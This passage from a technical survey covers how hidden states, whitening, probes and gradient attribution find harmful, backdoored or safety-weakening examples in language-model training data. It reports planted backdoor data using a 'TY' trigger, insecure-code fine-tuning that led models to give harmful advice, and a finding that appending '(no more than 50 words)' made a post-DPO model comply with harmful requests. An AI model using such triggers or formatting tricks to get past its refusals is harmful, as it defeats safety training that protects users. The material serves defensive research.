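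Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, measured how similar the vectors of clinical documents are in 13 model configurations. With Phi-3-mini, a general chat model, the average cosine between two documents was 0.97. If that model's vectors for other texts were equally alike, a cosine of 0.97 between a document and a known harmful request would mean little.

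A ranking depends only on the order of the similarities, so high values alone do not spoil it. Problems arise when the common part varies from text to text, since even modest variation there can outweigh everything else. Suppose the example request is (10, 1, 0). Text A, at (4, 1, 0), is the same kind of text with a smaller first coordinate, and text B, at (10, 0, 1), is a different kind. The collection's average is (8, 0.5, 0.5), and its coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5.

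| Similarity to the example | Text A, same kind | Text B, different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Cosine after centring | −0.87 | 0.78 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.37 | −0.64 |

Centring makes this ranking worse because the first coordinate still varies most. Whitening also divides each direction by its spread, so that no direction dominates just because it varies a lot. Mikkelsen used a form of it called ZCA:

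$$v'=\frac{W(v-\mu)}{\lVert W(v-\mu)\rVert},\qquad W=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average document vector, $U\Lambda U^{\top}$ is the documents' covariance matrix split into its main directions $U$ and their variances $\Lambda$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. The method needs no labels.

Mikkelsen tested it on three collections of 100 clinical documents, with 200 queries per collection and one correct document for each query. He computed the average and covariance from 80 documents and tested on queries about the other 20, ranking them against all 100. These are some of the MRR@10 results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

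| Model | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-base, trained for retrieval | 0.872 | 0.826 |
| MedCPT, trained for retrieval | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.523 | 0.683 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.424 | 0.585 |
| BERT-base | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| E5-Mistral-7B, trained for retrieval | 0.318 | 0.622 |

Whitening improved seven configurations by 0.066 to 0.304 and made the other six, all trained for retrieval, worse by 0.021 to 0.051. Mikkelsen attributes the losses to whitening disturbing a useful arrangement of the vectors that retrieval training had already produced. E5-Mistral-7B complicates this explanation because it was also trained for retrieval, yet it gained the most. Mikkelsen groups it with the models not trained for retrieval because of how it responded to whitening, so a developer cannot use the grouping to predict whether whitening will help. The average cosine doesn't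 predict this either, since E5-Mistral's was only 0.55.

The effect of whitening also depends on $\varepsilon$. Across the values Mikkelsen tried, it varied by as much as 0.75 for a single model and changed sign for several. This is partly because 80 documents determine only a small part of the covariance of vectors with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. A developer with a million documents would not have this problem. Whitening did not bring the general models up to the level of BM25 keyword search, which scored 0.87, 0.92 and 0.96 on the three collections.

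### Mean difference or Fisher direction

The choice between the two directions can greatly affect the ranking. Suppose target texts average 1 higher than other texts in each of two coordinates, so the mean difference is (1, 1). Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

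| Direction | Weights | Gap | Standard deviation | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Fisher | (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

The second coordinate alone would have an AUROC of 0.92. The mean-difference direction does worse because it adds a noisy coordinate at full weight. The gap between the mean-difference and Fisher directions is larger near the top of the ranking. If 1% of the collection is in the target domain and the threshold lets through 1% of other texts, precision is 8% with the mean-difference direction and 29% with the Fisher direction.

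Sadeghi and Becker found similar differences in real models. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, with $\lambda$ close to the average within-class variance per coordinate, while the mean difference had only 0.60 to 0.89. But in Llorente-Saguer's tests, a mean difference separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the chat template.

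Whitening offers a way to approximate the Fisher direction without labelling any non-target texts. If a share $p$ of the collection is in the target domain, the collection's average is $\mu=p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_0$, and therefore

$$\mu_1-\mu=(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Centring the average target vector on the whole collection thus gives the mean-difference direction, apart from its length. The dot product of a whitened document with the whitened target average is

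$$(v-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whole collection. It differs from the within-class covariance only by a term along $\mu_1-\mu_0$, which changes the length of the resulting direction but not where it points. This score therefore ranks documents in the same order as $\theta_\lambda$ with $\lambda=\varepsilon$.

Cosine similarity can change the order slightly because it also divides by the length of the whitened document vector. With only a few examples, the estimate of $\mu_1$ is the main weakness. Whitening magnifies errors in this estimate in directions where the collection varies little, and a larger $\varepsilon$ limits this effect.

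### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

Researchers also use these directions to steer models. Sadeghi and Becker's main result is that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best changes the model's behaviour.

To compare directions fairly, they scaled each push to change the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. For truthfulness, they measured how much the push favoured the true answer over the most likely false one, and for sentiment, how much it favoured positive words such as "great" after "Overall, the experience was".

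Steering worked best closer to the mean difference in all six combinations, with $\lambda$ at 10 to 316 times the average within-class variance. At the setting that was best or nearly best for detecting truthfulness, steering had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. In Gemma-3-12B, the mean difference barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) but still steered the answers. The best settings for detection and steering also differed in 59 of 60 tests across layers, and in all six combinations when the researchers used matching texts for both.

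In the two-coordinate example, the Fisher weights are (0.25, 4), so steering along them changes almost only the second coordinate, even though the two classes differ equally in both. Giving the noisy first coordinate little weight helps detection, but steering may require changing it too.

A direction known to control refusal, for example, may therefore not be the best one for finding harmful requests. The developer has to compare directions by how well they rank labelled texts. The experiment covered only truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned models, so the size of the difference for harmful requests is unknown.

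Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes from one model to another through a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin above 0.5 AUROC that the new model's own probes achieved. This could let a developer avoid relabelling when changing models, but the loss matters, because keeping 85% of the margin would lower an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.89.

### Choosing a layer

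An earlier layer may work better for search than the last one, because the last layer serves next-token prediction. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* trained probes to separate abstract from concrete prompts. The probes' accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. The most extreme contrast was already easy to detect in the early layers, so the choice of layer may matter more when the target texts closely resemble other texts.

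A fitted direction can work well across many layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the AUROC for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.886 an eighth of the way through the model, 0.960 just before the middle and 0.937 seven-eighths of the way through. From three-eighths of the depth onward, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for each combination of model and concept tested.

Cosine similarity may depend more on the layer. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeTriever*, used it to find a worked example to show CodeLlama-13B before it translated a question into a database query. They compared hidden states at an end-of-text token, using the Spider benchmark:

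| How the example was chosen | Correct database queries |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.74% |
| At random | 56.80% |
| Similarity at the last layer | 57.64% |
| Similarity at the best layer | 61.99% |
| Learned combination of layers | 68.38% |

Searching with the last layer was barely better than picking an example at random. Layers 10 to 20 of 40 did clearly better, though Feng and colleagues chose the best layer on the same questions they used for the final score. The learned combination used every fifth layer, with a small network for each, and did not require choosing one. On a second benchmark, BIRD, the differences were much smaller, with 27.77% for the last layer, 29.07% for the best one and 29.73% for the combination.

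Middle layers did very badly in two other experiments that compared averaged hidden states. In Mikkelsen's study, Phi-3-mini had an MRR@10 of 0.551 with its starting token vectors, 0.031 at layer 12 and 0.522 at the last layer. BioMistral-7B had a similar dip. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split long texts in two and used the first part of each to search for the second. Retrieval worked best with hidden states from the earliest layers, then quickly got worse and recovered only partly in later layers.

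The starting vectors ignore context, but they can be enough to match a query to a document when the two share distinctive words. The dip in cosine similarity's performance in the middle layers probably doesn't mean that those layers lack the information, because probes often work best there. More likely, parts of the hidden states unrelated to the match dominate the raw cosine there. A developer training a probe can reasonably start near the middle, but one using cosine similarity should test several layers on labelled data.

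### Attention values and MLP outputs

Instead of the hidden state, also called the residual stream, the developer can read the attention and MLP outputs that each layer adds to it. Within the attention step, there is another candidate, the value vector:

$$\text{value}_t^{\,l}=\mathrm{LN}(r_t^{\,l-1})\,W_V^{\,l}.$$

LN rescales the token's hidden state, and $W_V$ is a learned matrix. The attention output at a token is a weighted sum of the values of that token and earlier ones, multiplied by another learned matrix.

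Zhang and colleagues averaged the values over all tokens and over several late layers, without further training. The table gives their average scores on 14 tasks, including retrieval, clustering, classification and sentence similarity.

| Vector | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Weighted average of the hidden states | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| PromptEOL | 43.55 | 41.77 |
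| MetaEOL, eight prompts | 50.83 | 52.72 |
| Average of the attention values | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| Attention output at the end of a prompt | 54.98 | 56.84 |

The largest gains were in retrieval. On SciFact, a search for papers that bear on scientific claims, Llama-2-7B's NDCG at 10 was 2.17 with the last token, 27.16 with PromptEOL and 54.58 with the averaged values. PromptEOL did better on sentence similarity. The choice of layers does not explain the overall gain, since averaging hidden states over layers picked on validation data scored only 33.14. For Qwen3-8B, the averaged values come to only 1,024 numbers per document, so a million documents would take up about 2 gigabytes instead of 8.

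A value vector is a linear function of the rescaled hidden state, so it cannot contain information that the hidden state lacks. Value vectors probably improve similarity ranking by shrinking the parts of the hidden state that interfere with cosine similarity, which whitening also does. Comparing them with whitened hidden states would show how much of the improvement is specific to attention values. A linear probe may benefit less because it can learn to ignore the interfering parts.

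Yet the choice of signal appears to matter for probes too. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compared hidden states with attention and MLP outputs in conversations about chemical and biological weapons. It used a version of AUROC that puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. For chemical weapons, MLP outputs beat hidden states by 12 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6 in Qwen3-8B and 10.9 in Gemma-2-9B. For biological weapons, attention outputs did best in Llama and Gemma and MLP outputs did best in Qwen, beating hidden states by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

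These probes read all layers together, so they could have recovered the combined attention and MLP output by subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next. Providing the outputs separately may make the useful pattern easier to learn from limited data. The best signal changed with both the model and the subject, so the developer has to choose it on validation data.

### Probes, an embedding model and the model's own answer

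A developer could also use a model already trained for retrieval, or ask a language model whether each text belongs to the target domain. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compared these options on sentences from company reports and news articles. People had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). The researchers put each sentence inside a prompt about the topic before reading the hidden states. They trained a linear classifier at each layer and combined the layers' scores with logistic regression.

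For the model's own answer, they asked a yes-or-no question and scored each sentence by

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

This is close to a linear probe that needs no labels. When each answer is one token, the log of $P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no})$ is $(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})^{\top}r^{L}$, a weighted sum of the last hidden state's entries with weights from the unembedding matrix. The table shows the AUROC of each method.

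| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B's own answer | 0.980 | 0.937 | 0.830 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.983 | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Logistic regression on Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.918 |

The probe and the embedding model were about equally good. The probe beat the model's own answer for every model and topic, but its ranking was only slightly better for environmental content and clearly better for governance. Accuracy can exaggerate the gap. With Llama-3.1-8B on environmental content, the probe was right 94.5% of the time and the model's answer 86.4%, while their AUROCs were 0.985 and 0.969. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the model's threshold for answering yes.

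The comparison also slightly favours the probe. The researchers chose the probe's prompts partly by their results on the sentences used for the final score, and they tested the model's own answer on only 500 of those sentences. Their best probes were 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than classifiers fine-tuned for each topic, but more accurate than directions from a recursive feature machine, the kind of nonlinear predictor used in *Aggregate and conquer*.

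Word counts scored within 0.033 of the probe on all three topics, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the relevant sentences. The probe's advantage could be larger for harmful requests, which share much of their vocabulary with harmless texts, but this dataset cannot show that.

### Mapping hidden states into an embedding space

Another approach is to train a small network to turn a general model's hidden states into the vectors an embedding model would have produced. *One Model Is Enough* (Jiang, 2026) did this for an AI agent that writes search queries during a conversation. Normally, a separate embedding model reads each finished query. Jiang instead took the final-layer hidden states that Qwen3-8B had already computed while writing the query, and trained a 25-million-parameter network to map them into the space of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

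Training combined three goals: matching the embedding model's vector for each query, keeping different queries apart, and ranking documents in the same order as the embedding model. The first goal alone gave a recall at 10 of 0.567, and the second alone gave 0.498. The third alone gave only 0.001 because it gave the network no starting point in the embedding space. All three together reached 0.595, and slower, longer training raised this to 0.607.

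| Measure | Separate embedding model | Mapped hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 10 | 0.637 | 0.607 |
| MRR@10 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| NDCG at 10 | 0.402 | 0.367 |
| Typical time per query | 43.5 ms | 2.0 ms |

Jiang reports in the abstract that the method keeps 97% of retrieval quality, but by these figures it keeps 95% of recall and 89% of MRR. The larger drop in MRR means the correct document more often appeared lower in the top ten. The test used one set of conversations and two models from the same family, which may make the mapping easier to learn.

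Training needs no human relevance labels, because the embedding model supplies the targets. But the method saves time only on queries, because the embedding model still has to process every document. A search for harmful requests in a large collection has few queries and many documents, so the method would help only if the developer already had hidden states for the documents and trained a similar network to map them to embeddings.

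## Searching training data for harmful or unwanted examples

Most of the tests so far compared a ranking with labels that people or other models had given the texts. With training data, researchers can also test a search by retraining the model without the examples it finds. If those examples caused the model's bad behaviour, removing them should reduce it. A simpler check is to plant known bad examples in clean data and count how many the search finds. The two checks can disagree, because an example can resemble a behaviour without having caused it.

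### Planted examples

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues introduce Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), which ranks fine-tuning examples by how likely they are to have caused a model's bad answer to a given prompt. For the main test, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a base rate of 5%. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 0.53% of held-out harmful requests after fine-tuning on clean data, and to 100% after fine-tuning on the mixture.

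RepT represents each example by two vectors joined end to end:

$$h = [\,H_{\text{last}}\,;\; g_{\text{first}}\,].$$

$H_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the final token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. $g_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the training loss at the first token of the answer, which records how a small change to that token's hidden state would change the loss. At the last layer, leaving aside a final rescaling step, the gradient at a token is

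$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = \sum_w P(w)\,u_w - u_y,$$

where $y$ is the token that actually comes next and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. The gradient therefore depends on the answer, while the hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt.

RepT ranks each training example by the cosine similarity between its joined vector and that of the bad answer. Li and colleagues compared it with several methods that use gradients with respect to the model's weights. One of these, LESS, ranks examples by how similarly they and the bad answer would change the weights. The table shows precision at k for Llama-2-7B.

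| Planted examples | Base rate | k | RepT | LESS | Best other gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 10 | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.635 |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 250 | 0.988 | 0.240 | 0.188 |
| Backdoor | 5% | 10 | 1.000 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Backdoor | 5% | 250 | 0.998 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Wrong facts about silver | 10% | 10 | 0.993 | 0.363 | 0.759 |
| Wrong facts about silver | 10% | 100 | 0.939 | 0.177 | 0.391 |

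The larger k in each task equals the number of planted examples, so a perfect search would score 1. RepT's top 250 contained about 247 of the 250 harmful examples, while LESS's contained 60. LESS still put nine harmful examples in its top ten, so someone who only wanted a few samples would have noticed little difference between the two methods.

In the backdoor task, the researchers added the trigger "TY" to the start of some instructions and changed the sentiment of the answers. The gradient methods did little better than chance, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the clean and poisoned examples. Because every poisoned instruction began with "TY", a keyword search would probably have worked too. None of the competing methods compared the texts by their words or used an embedding model, so the results do not show that finding such examples requires hidden states.

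The harmful examples may also have been easy to find. They came from datasets built to test safety, while the clean ones came from a general instruction set, so a score that tracked the source of a text would have done well. Harmful examples would also be rarer in a real collection. Three false hits among 4,750 clean examples is a false-positive rate of 0.06%. At the same rates, if 0.1% of a million documents were harmful, about 61% of the hits would be correct.

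RepT's results are not results for the hidden state alone. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that the state and gradient together did better than either alone in all three of their models. Pooling the features of all tokens did worse. This supports reading the end of the prompt, but a search that stored only that state should not expect a P@10 of 0.996. The balance between the parts matters too. The cosine between two joined vectors has the numerator

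$$H_{\text{last}}\cdot H'_{\text{last}} + g_{\text{first}}\cdot g'_{\text{first}},$$

so unless the developer rescales them, whichever part has the longer vectors has more influence on the ranking.

The gradient requires a backward pass through the model for each example, but computing it takes much less work than computing a gradient for every weight. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B's weights, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56. With LoRA on the 70-billion-parameter version, LESS was slightly faster, but its P@100 was 0.380, compared with 0.985 for RepT. LESS's P@100 on the 7B model with LoRA differed widely between the efficiency comparison (0.851) and the main results (0.425).

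### Ordinary words in unsafe texts

Pooling all tokens may have hurt RepT because most words in a harmful text are ordinary. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) addresses this problem. Neutral tokens in an unsafe text, such as stop words and harmless facts, add noise when a search compares the text with training examples.

This can spoil a ranking. Suppose 10% of an unsafe text's average vector comes from unsafe content and 90% from neutral wording, so the vector is $0.1u + 0.9n$, where $u$ and $n$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A harmless text with the same neutral wording has the vector $n$. Another unsafe text with unrelated neutral wording has the vector $0.1u + 0.9n'$.

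| Compared with the unsafe text | Cosine | Cosine without the neutral parts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, same neutral wording | 0.99 | nothing left to compare |
| Unsafe text, different neutral wording | 0.01 | 1 |

The harmless text ranks far above the unsafe text until the neutral parts are removed. The ICML method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces noise in the representations of both the training examples and the unsafe targets. This significantly improved searches for jailbreak data and gender bias, and the method outperformed the best existing methods, which were mostly moderation classifiers.

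Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, describe an earlier version that used gradients with respect to the model's weights. They found that unsafe tokens have unusually strong gradients, but that summing the gradients over a long answer obscures them with those of neutral tokens. Their remedy in this version was to start from a few confirmed unsafe training examples instead of the model's long harmful answers. To find these examples, they screened the training data with Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, and had people check its hits, which numbered fewer than 200. They then searched for training examples with similar gradients. On jailbreak data, this raised AUPRC by up to 7.5% over existing detectors.

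Their test set was harder than RepT's in two ways. About 0.2% of its roughly 41,800 examples were unsafe (97 from one source, or 65 from another). It also contained more than a hundred harmful prompts with safe answers, and a search that reads only the end of the prompt cannot distinguish a dangerous example from a useful refusal of the same request.

### A fault that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The model's developers released versions from before and after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time. Other formatting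 instructions had a similar effect.

Xiao and Aranguri averaged hidden states over the tokens of a response. Let $m(x,y)$ be this average for prompt $x$ and response $y$, at layer 20 of the model from before DPO. They found 150 prompts on which only the later version complied, and computed

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[m(x_j, y_j^{\text{comply}}) - m(x_j, y_j^{\text{refuse}})\big], \qquad d_i = m(x_i, y_i^{\text{accepted}}) - m(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}}).$$

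The vector $b$ represents the change in behaviour, and $d_i$ represents what training pair $i$ rewards. All 378,000 pairs were ranked by the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $b$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared subject matter and leaves more of the difference between complying and refusing.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude, sexual or mocking request and the rejected one refused. The five lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. Not all the requests were clearly harmful. One of the top five asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and in one of the bottom five the accepted response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The search seems to have found pairs that reward compliance where another model had refused, a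 broader category than harmful requests with formatting instructions.

The researchers did not measure P@k. They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, repeated the DPO training and tested the new model on 120 harmful requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Harmful answers fell by 63%. When they kept the pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected responses, harmful answers fell by 78%.

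Removal is the better test of what caused the fault, because swapping the labels also gives the model up to 30,000 new examples that reward refusing. Those could reduce harmful answers even if the original pairs had played no part. Swapping slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while removal had no noticeable negative effect on them. Both changes slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

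The ranking also pointed to particular sources. Twenty language models had written the responses, and dropping every pair that involved any of four models cut harmful answers by 84%. The most effective set of four came from a version of the search that scored each pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 examples, instead of its similarity to their average. The 84% drop isn't directly comparable with the 63% drop, because dropping four models probably removed much more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would have removed more than a third of the pairs.

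Xiao and Aranguri compared their hidden-state ranking with a version of LESS adapted to DPO and with GPT-5-mini, a language model that judged the toxicity of both responses in each pair. The hidden-state ranking gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better at the smallest removal size. Someone who plans to read only a few hundred pairs might therefore do better with one of those methods.

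| Ranking method | Cost of ranking the full dataset |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | about $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | about $320 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | about $500 |

The $30 does not include the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers wrote 8,000 prompts with the help of another language model, generated 100 responses to each from both versions of OLMo, with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses. That is over four times as many as the judge scored in the training data. The gradient method also had this cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but scoring the training data with the judge did not. The search is cheap for a developer who already has examples of the fault or wants to rank several datasets with the same direction.

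### Resembling a behaviour and causing it

A closer look at gradients shows why similar hidden states don't guarantee a similar effect on training. Consider one token and one layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix. The gradient for those weights is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ records how the loss would change with the layer's output. For two examples, the dot product of the gradients is

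$$\langle \delta x^{\top},\, \delta' x'^{\top}\rangle = (x\cdot x')\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

The first factor compares activations, as a hidden-state search does, and the second compares the corrections that training would make. A harmful request might appear twice in the training data, once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer. At the last token of the prompt, $x$ is the same in both examples, but the corrections differ because the answers do. If the corrections point in opposite directions, the product is negative, and a training step on one example makes the other answer less likely. A search on the prompt's last hidden state would give both examples the same score.

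Real models have many layers and tokens, and more accurate methods also account for how sensitive the loss is to each combination of weights. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing RepSim, which searches by hidden-state similarity, with several gradient methods. These included their own method, which compresses gradients so that it can store more detailed ones.

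They retrained GPT-2 small on different subsets of its data and checked how well the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the new model's output. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect. Retraining Olmo 3 7B many times would have taken too much compute, so they trained it for one extra step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the target text rose.

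| Method | Correlation with retraining, GPT-2 small | Rise in probability, Olmo 3 7B | Storage, Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (RepSim) | 0.010 | 0.144% | 17 GiB |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.411% | 1,639 GiB |
| LoGRA, with sensitivity correction | 0.312 | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB |
| LoRIF, most accurate setting | 0.343 | 0.986% | 647 GiB |

Hidden-state similarity had almost no correlation with the effects of retraining. It was much faster, though, scoring 1,000 queries against the Olmo data in about 7 seconds, while the most accurate LoRIF setting took about 470 seconds. The plain gradient dot product also did badly in GPT-2 small, so using gradients does not by itself make a method accurate.

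The GPT-2 queries were ordinary Wikipedia passages, and the Olmo queries were answers to prompts from a general training set, so neither experiment tested a search for the data behind one harmful behaviour. RepT's planted examples resembled the bad answers and were also known to have caused them, so its test could not separate resemblance from cause. In the Goodfire experiment, the averaged difference vectors were designed to isolate one change in behaviour, and retraining showed that the top-ranked pairs contributed to it. Hidden states can therefore help find the data behind a particular fault, even if they don't reliably show what influenced an arbitrary sentence.

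Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how often 12 attribution methods agree across 35 fine-tuned models. The methods included similarity between last-token states and between averaged states at the final layer. For random pairs of training examples, they used one method's scores to predict which example another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy between hidden-state and gradient methods never exceeded 65% on average, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same type. They therefore advise against using one type as a low-compute first filter for another.

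Their examples show what the methods rank as similar, though the study did not test which ranking was right. Last-token states, gradients and an embedding model sometimes placed refusals of unsafe requests next to questions about a model's knowledge cutoff date. Both may lead to the same kind of answer, such as a statement of what the assistant can't do or doesn't know. In a search for harmful requests, the questions about dates would be false hits.

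Conversely, some training examples look harmless but still weaken a model's safety. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. The code contains no harmful advice, so its text is hard to connect with the behaviour. To separate 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar but secure ones, they compared the code's gradients with those of the harmful answers. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above chance.

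They then took Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% that a language model rated least safe based on content. The table shows how often an automated attack made models fine-tuned on the remaining examples answer harmful requests.

| Model | All data | Language model's filter | Gradient filter |
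|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter removed a disproportionate number of failed Python runs and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features weaken safety, but the results show that judging examples by their content can miss data that matters. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing behaviour to training data, also suggests this. In one of its settings, a model retrained without the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS was safer than one retrained without the 30 ranked highest by WildGuard, a moderation classifier.

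If the labels mark harmful content, a failed Python run in the top 100 counts as a mistake under P@k, even if removing it from the training data would make the model safer.

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether hidden states could also find the harmless-looking examples. They describe 2024 work by He and colleagues that ranked benign data by gradients or last-token hidden states. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples chosen by gradients raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Many of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

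### Filtering fine-tuning data by its last token

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, give the best evidence that last-token hidden states can identify such data. Their method takes pairs of unsafe and safe answers to harmful requests and reads the last token of each in three aligned models. For each model, it finds 16 main directions among the unsafe answers and 16 among the safe ones. A training example's closeness to either group is the share of its squared length that lies along that group's directions:

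$$\phi(h,U)=\frac{\lVert UU^{\top}h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

The columns of $U$ are the 16 directions. The risk score is the closeness to the unsafe group minus the closeness to the safe group, averaged over the three models.

Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, and fine-tuned four other models on the rest. Harmful requests succeeded 15.1% of the time on average across both datasets and two safety tests, compared with 48.0% without filtering and 42.4% after removing a random 20%. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, an earlier method that also uses hidden states from safety-sensitive layers, reduced the average to 24.9%. On about 14,000 Dolly examples, DataShield took 64 minutes, while the gradient-based method from He and colleagues took 503 minutes.

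An ablation on Dolly shows how much the score matters when the reading position is fixed. It reports success rates for harmful requests on HEx-PHI, one of the safety tests.

| Examples removed from Dolly | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3-medium | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 64.5% | 31.2% |
| Random 20% | 27.2% | 61.8% | 22.7% |
| Closest to unsafe directions | 37.8% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| Highest risk by average vectors | 19.3% | 28.1% | 18.1% |
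| Highest risk by 16 directions each | 7.6% | 19.1% | 5.5% |

For two of the three models, removing the examples closest to unsafe answers was worse than removing random examples or removing nothing. One possible reason is that the method does not centre the vectors before finding the main directions, so the unsafe directions may include much of what all texts have in common. Subtracting each example's closeness to safe answers cancels much of that common part. A developer who has examples of only the unwanted behaviour should therefore collect matching examples of good behaviour.

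DataShield can also score parts of an answer. Because hidden states carry earlier content forward, the score in one answer rose at the word "bomb" and stayed high over the harmless words that followed. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the score with half the change in the score from one token to the next, and gave each segment its largest value. Training then kept the riskiest segments in the text but excluded them from the loss. In an ablation, using the change instead of the score itself reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 14.1% to 9.4% on HarmBench, the other safety test.

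### Filtering tokens before pretraining

Skipping the loss on selected tokens also works during pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to stop models from learning it without harming their knowledge of biology. They labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, and used the labels to train a classifier that needed little enough compute to run on all the training data. They then skipped the loss on medical tokens, and in a second version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

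For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the tokens made learning medicine over 7,000 times less efficient, meaning an unfiltered model could reach the same performance on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents made it only about 30 times less efficient. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also reduced the model's ability in biology less, because a document with a few medical sentences could keep the rest of its text.

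Lowering the classifier's threshold removed more medical tokens, but also more non-medical ones. Rathi and Radford found that with a lower threshold and enough pretraining compute, even a weak classifier could be highly effective. This kind of filter depends on high recall, so P@k would be a poor measure of its performance.

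## Base models and aligned models compared

A developer who searches by hidden states can use either a base model or the aligned model trained from it to read the documents. The choice depends on whether both models contain the information needed to find the target texts, whether that information lies along the same direction in both, and which model places more targets at the top of the list. For harmful requests, there is good evidence that both contain the information and some evidence about the direction, but very little about which model ranks better.

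### Detection with and without safety training

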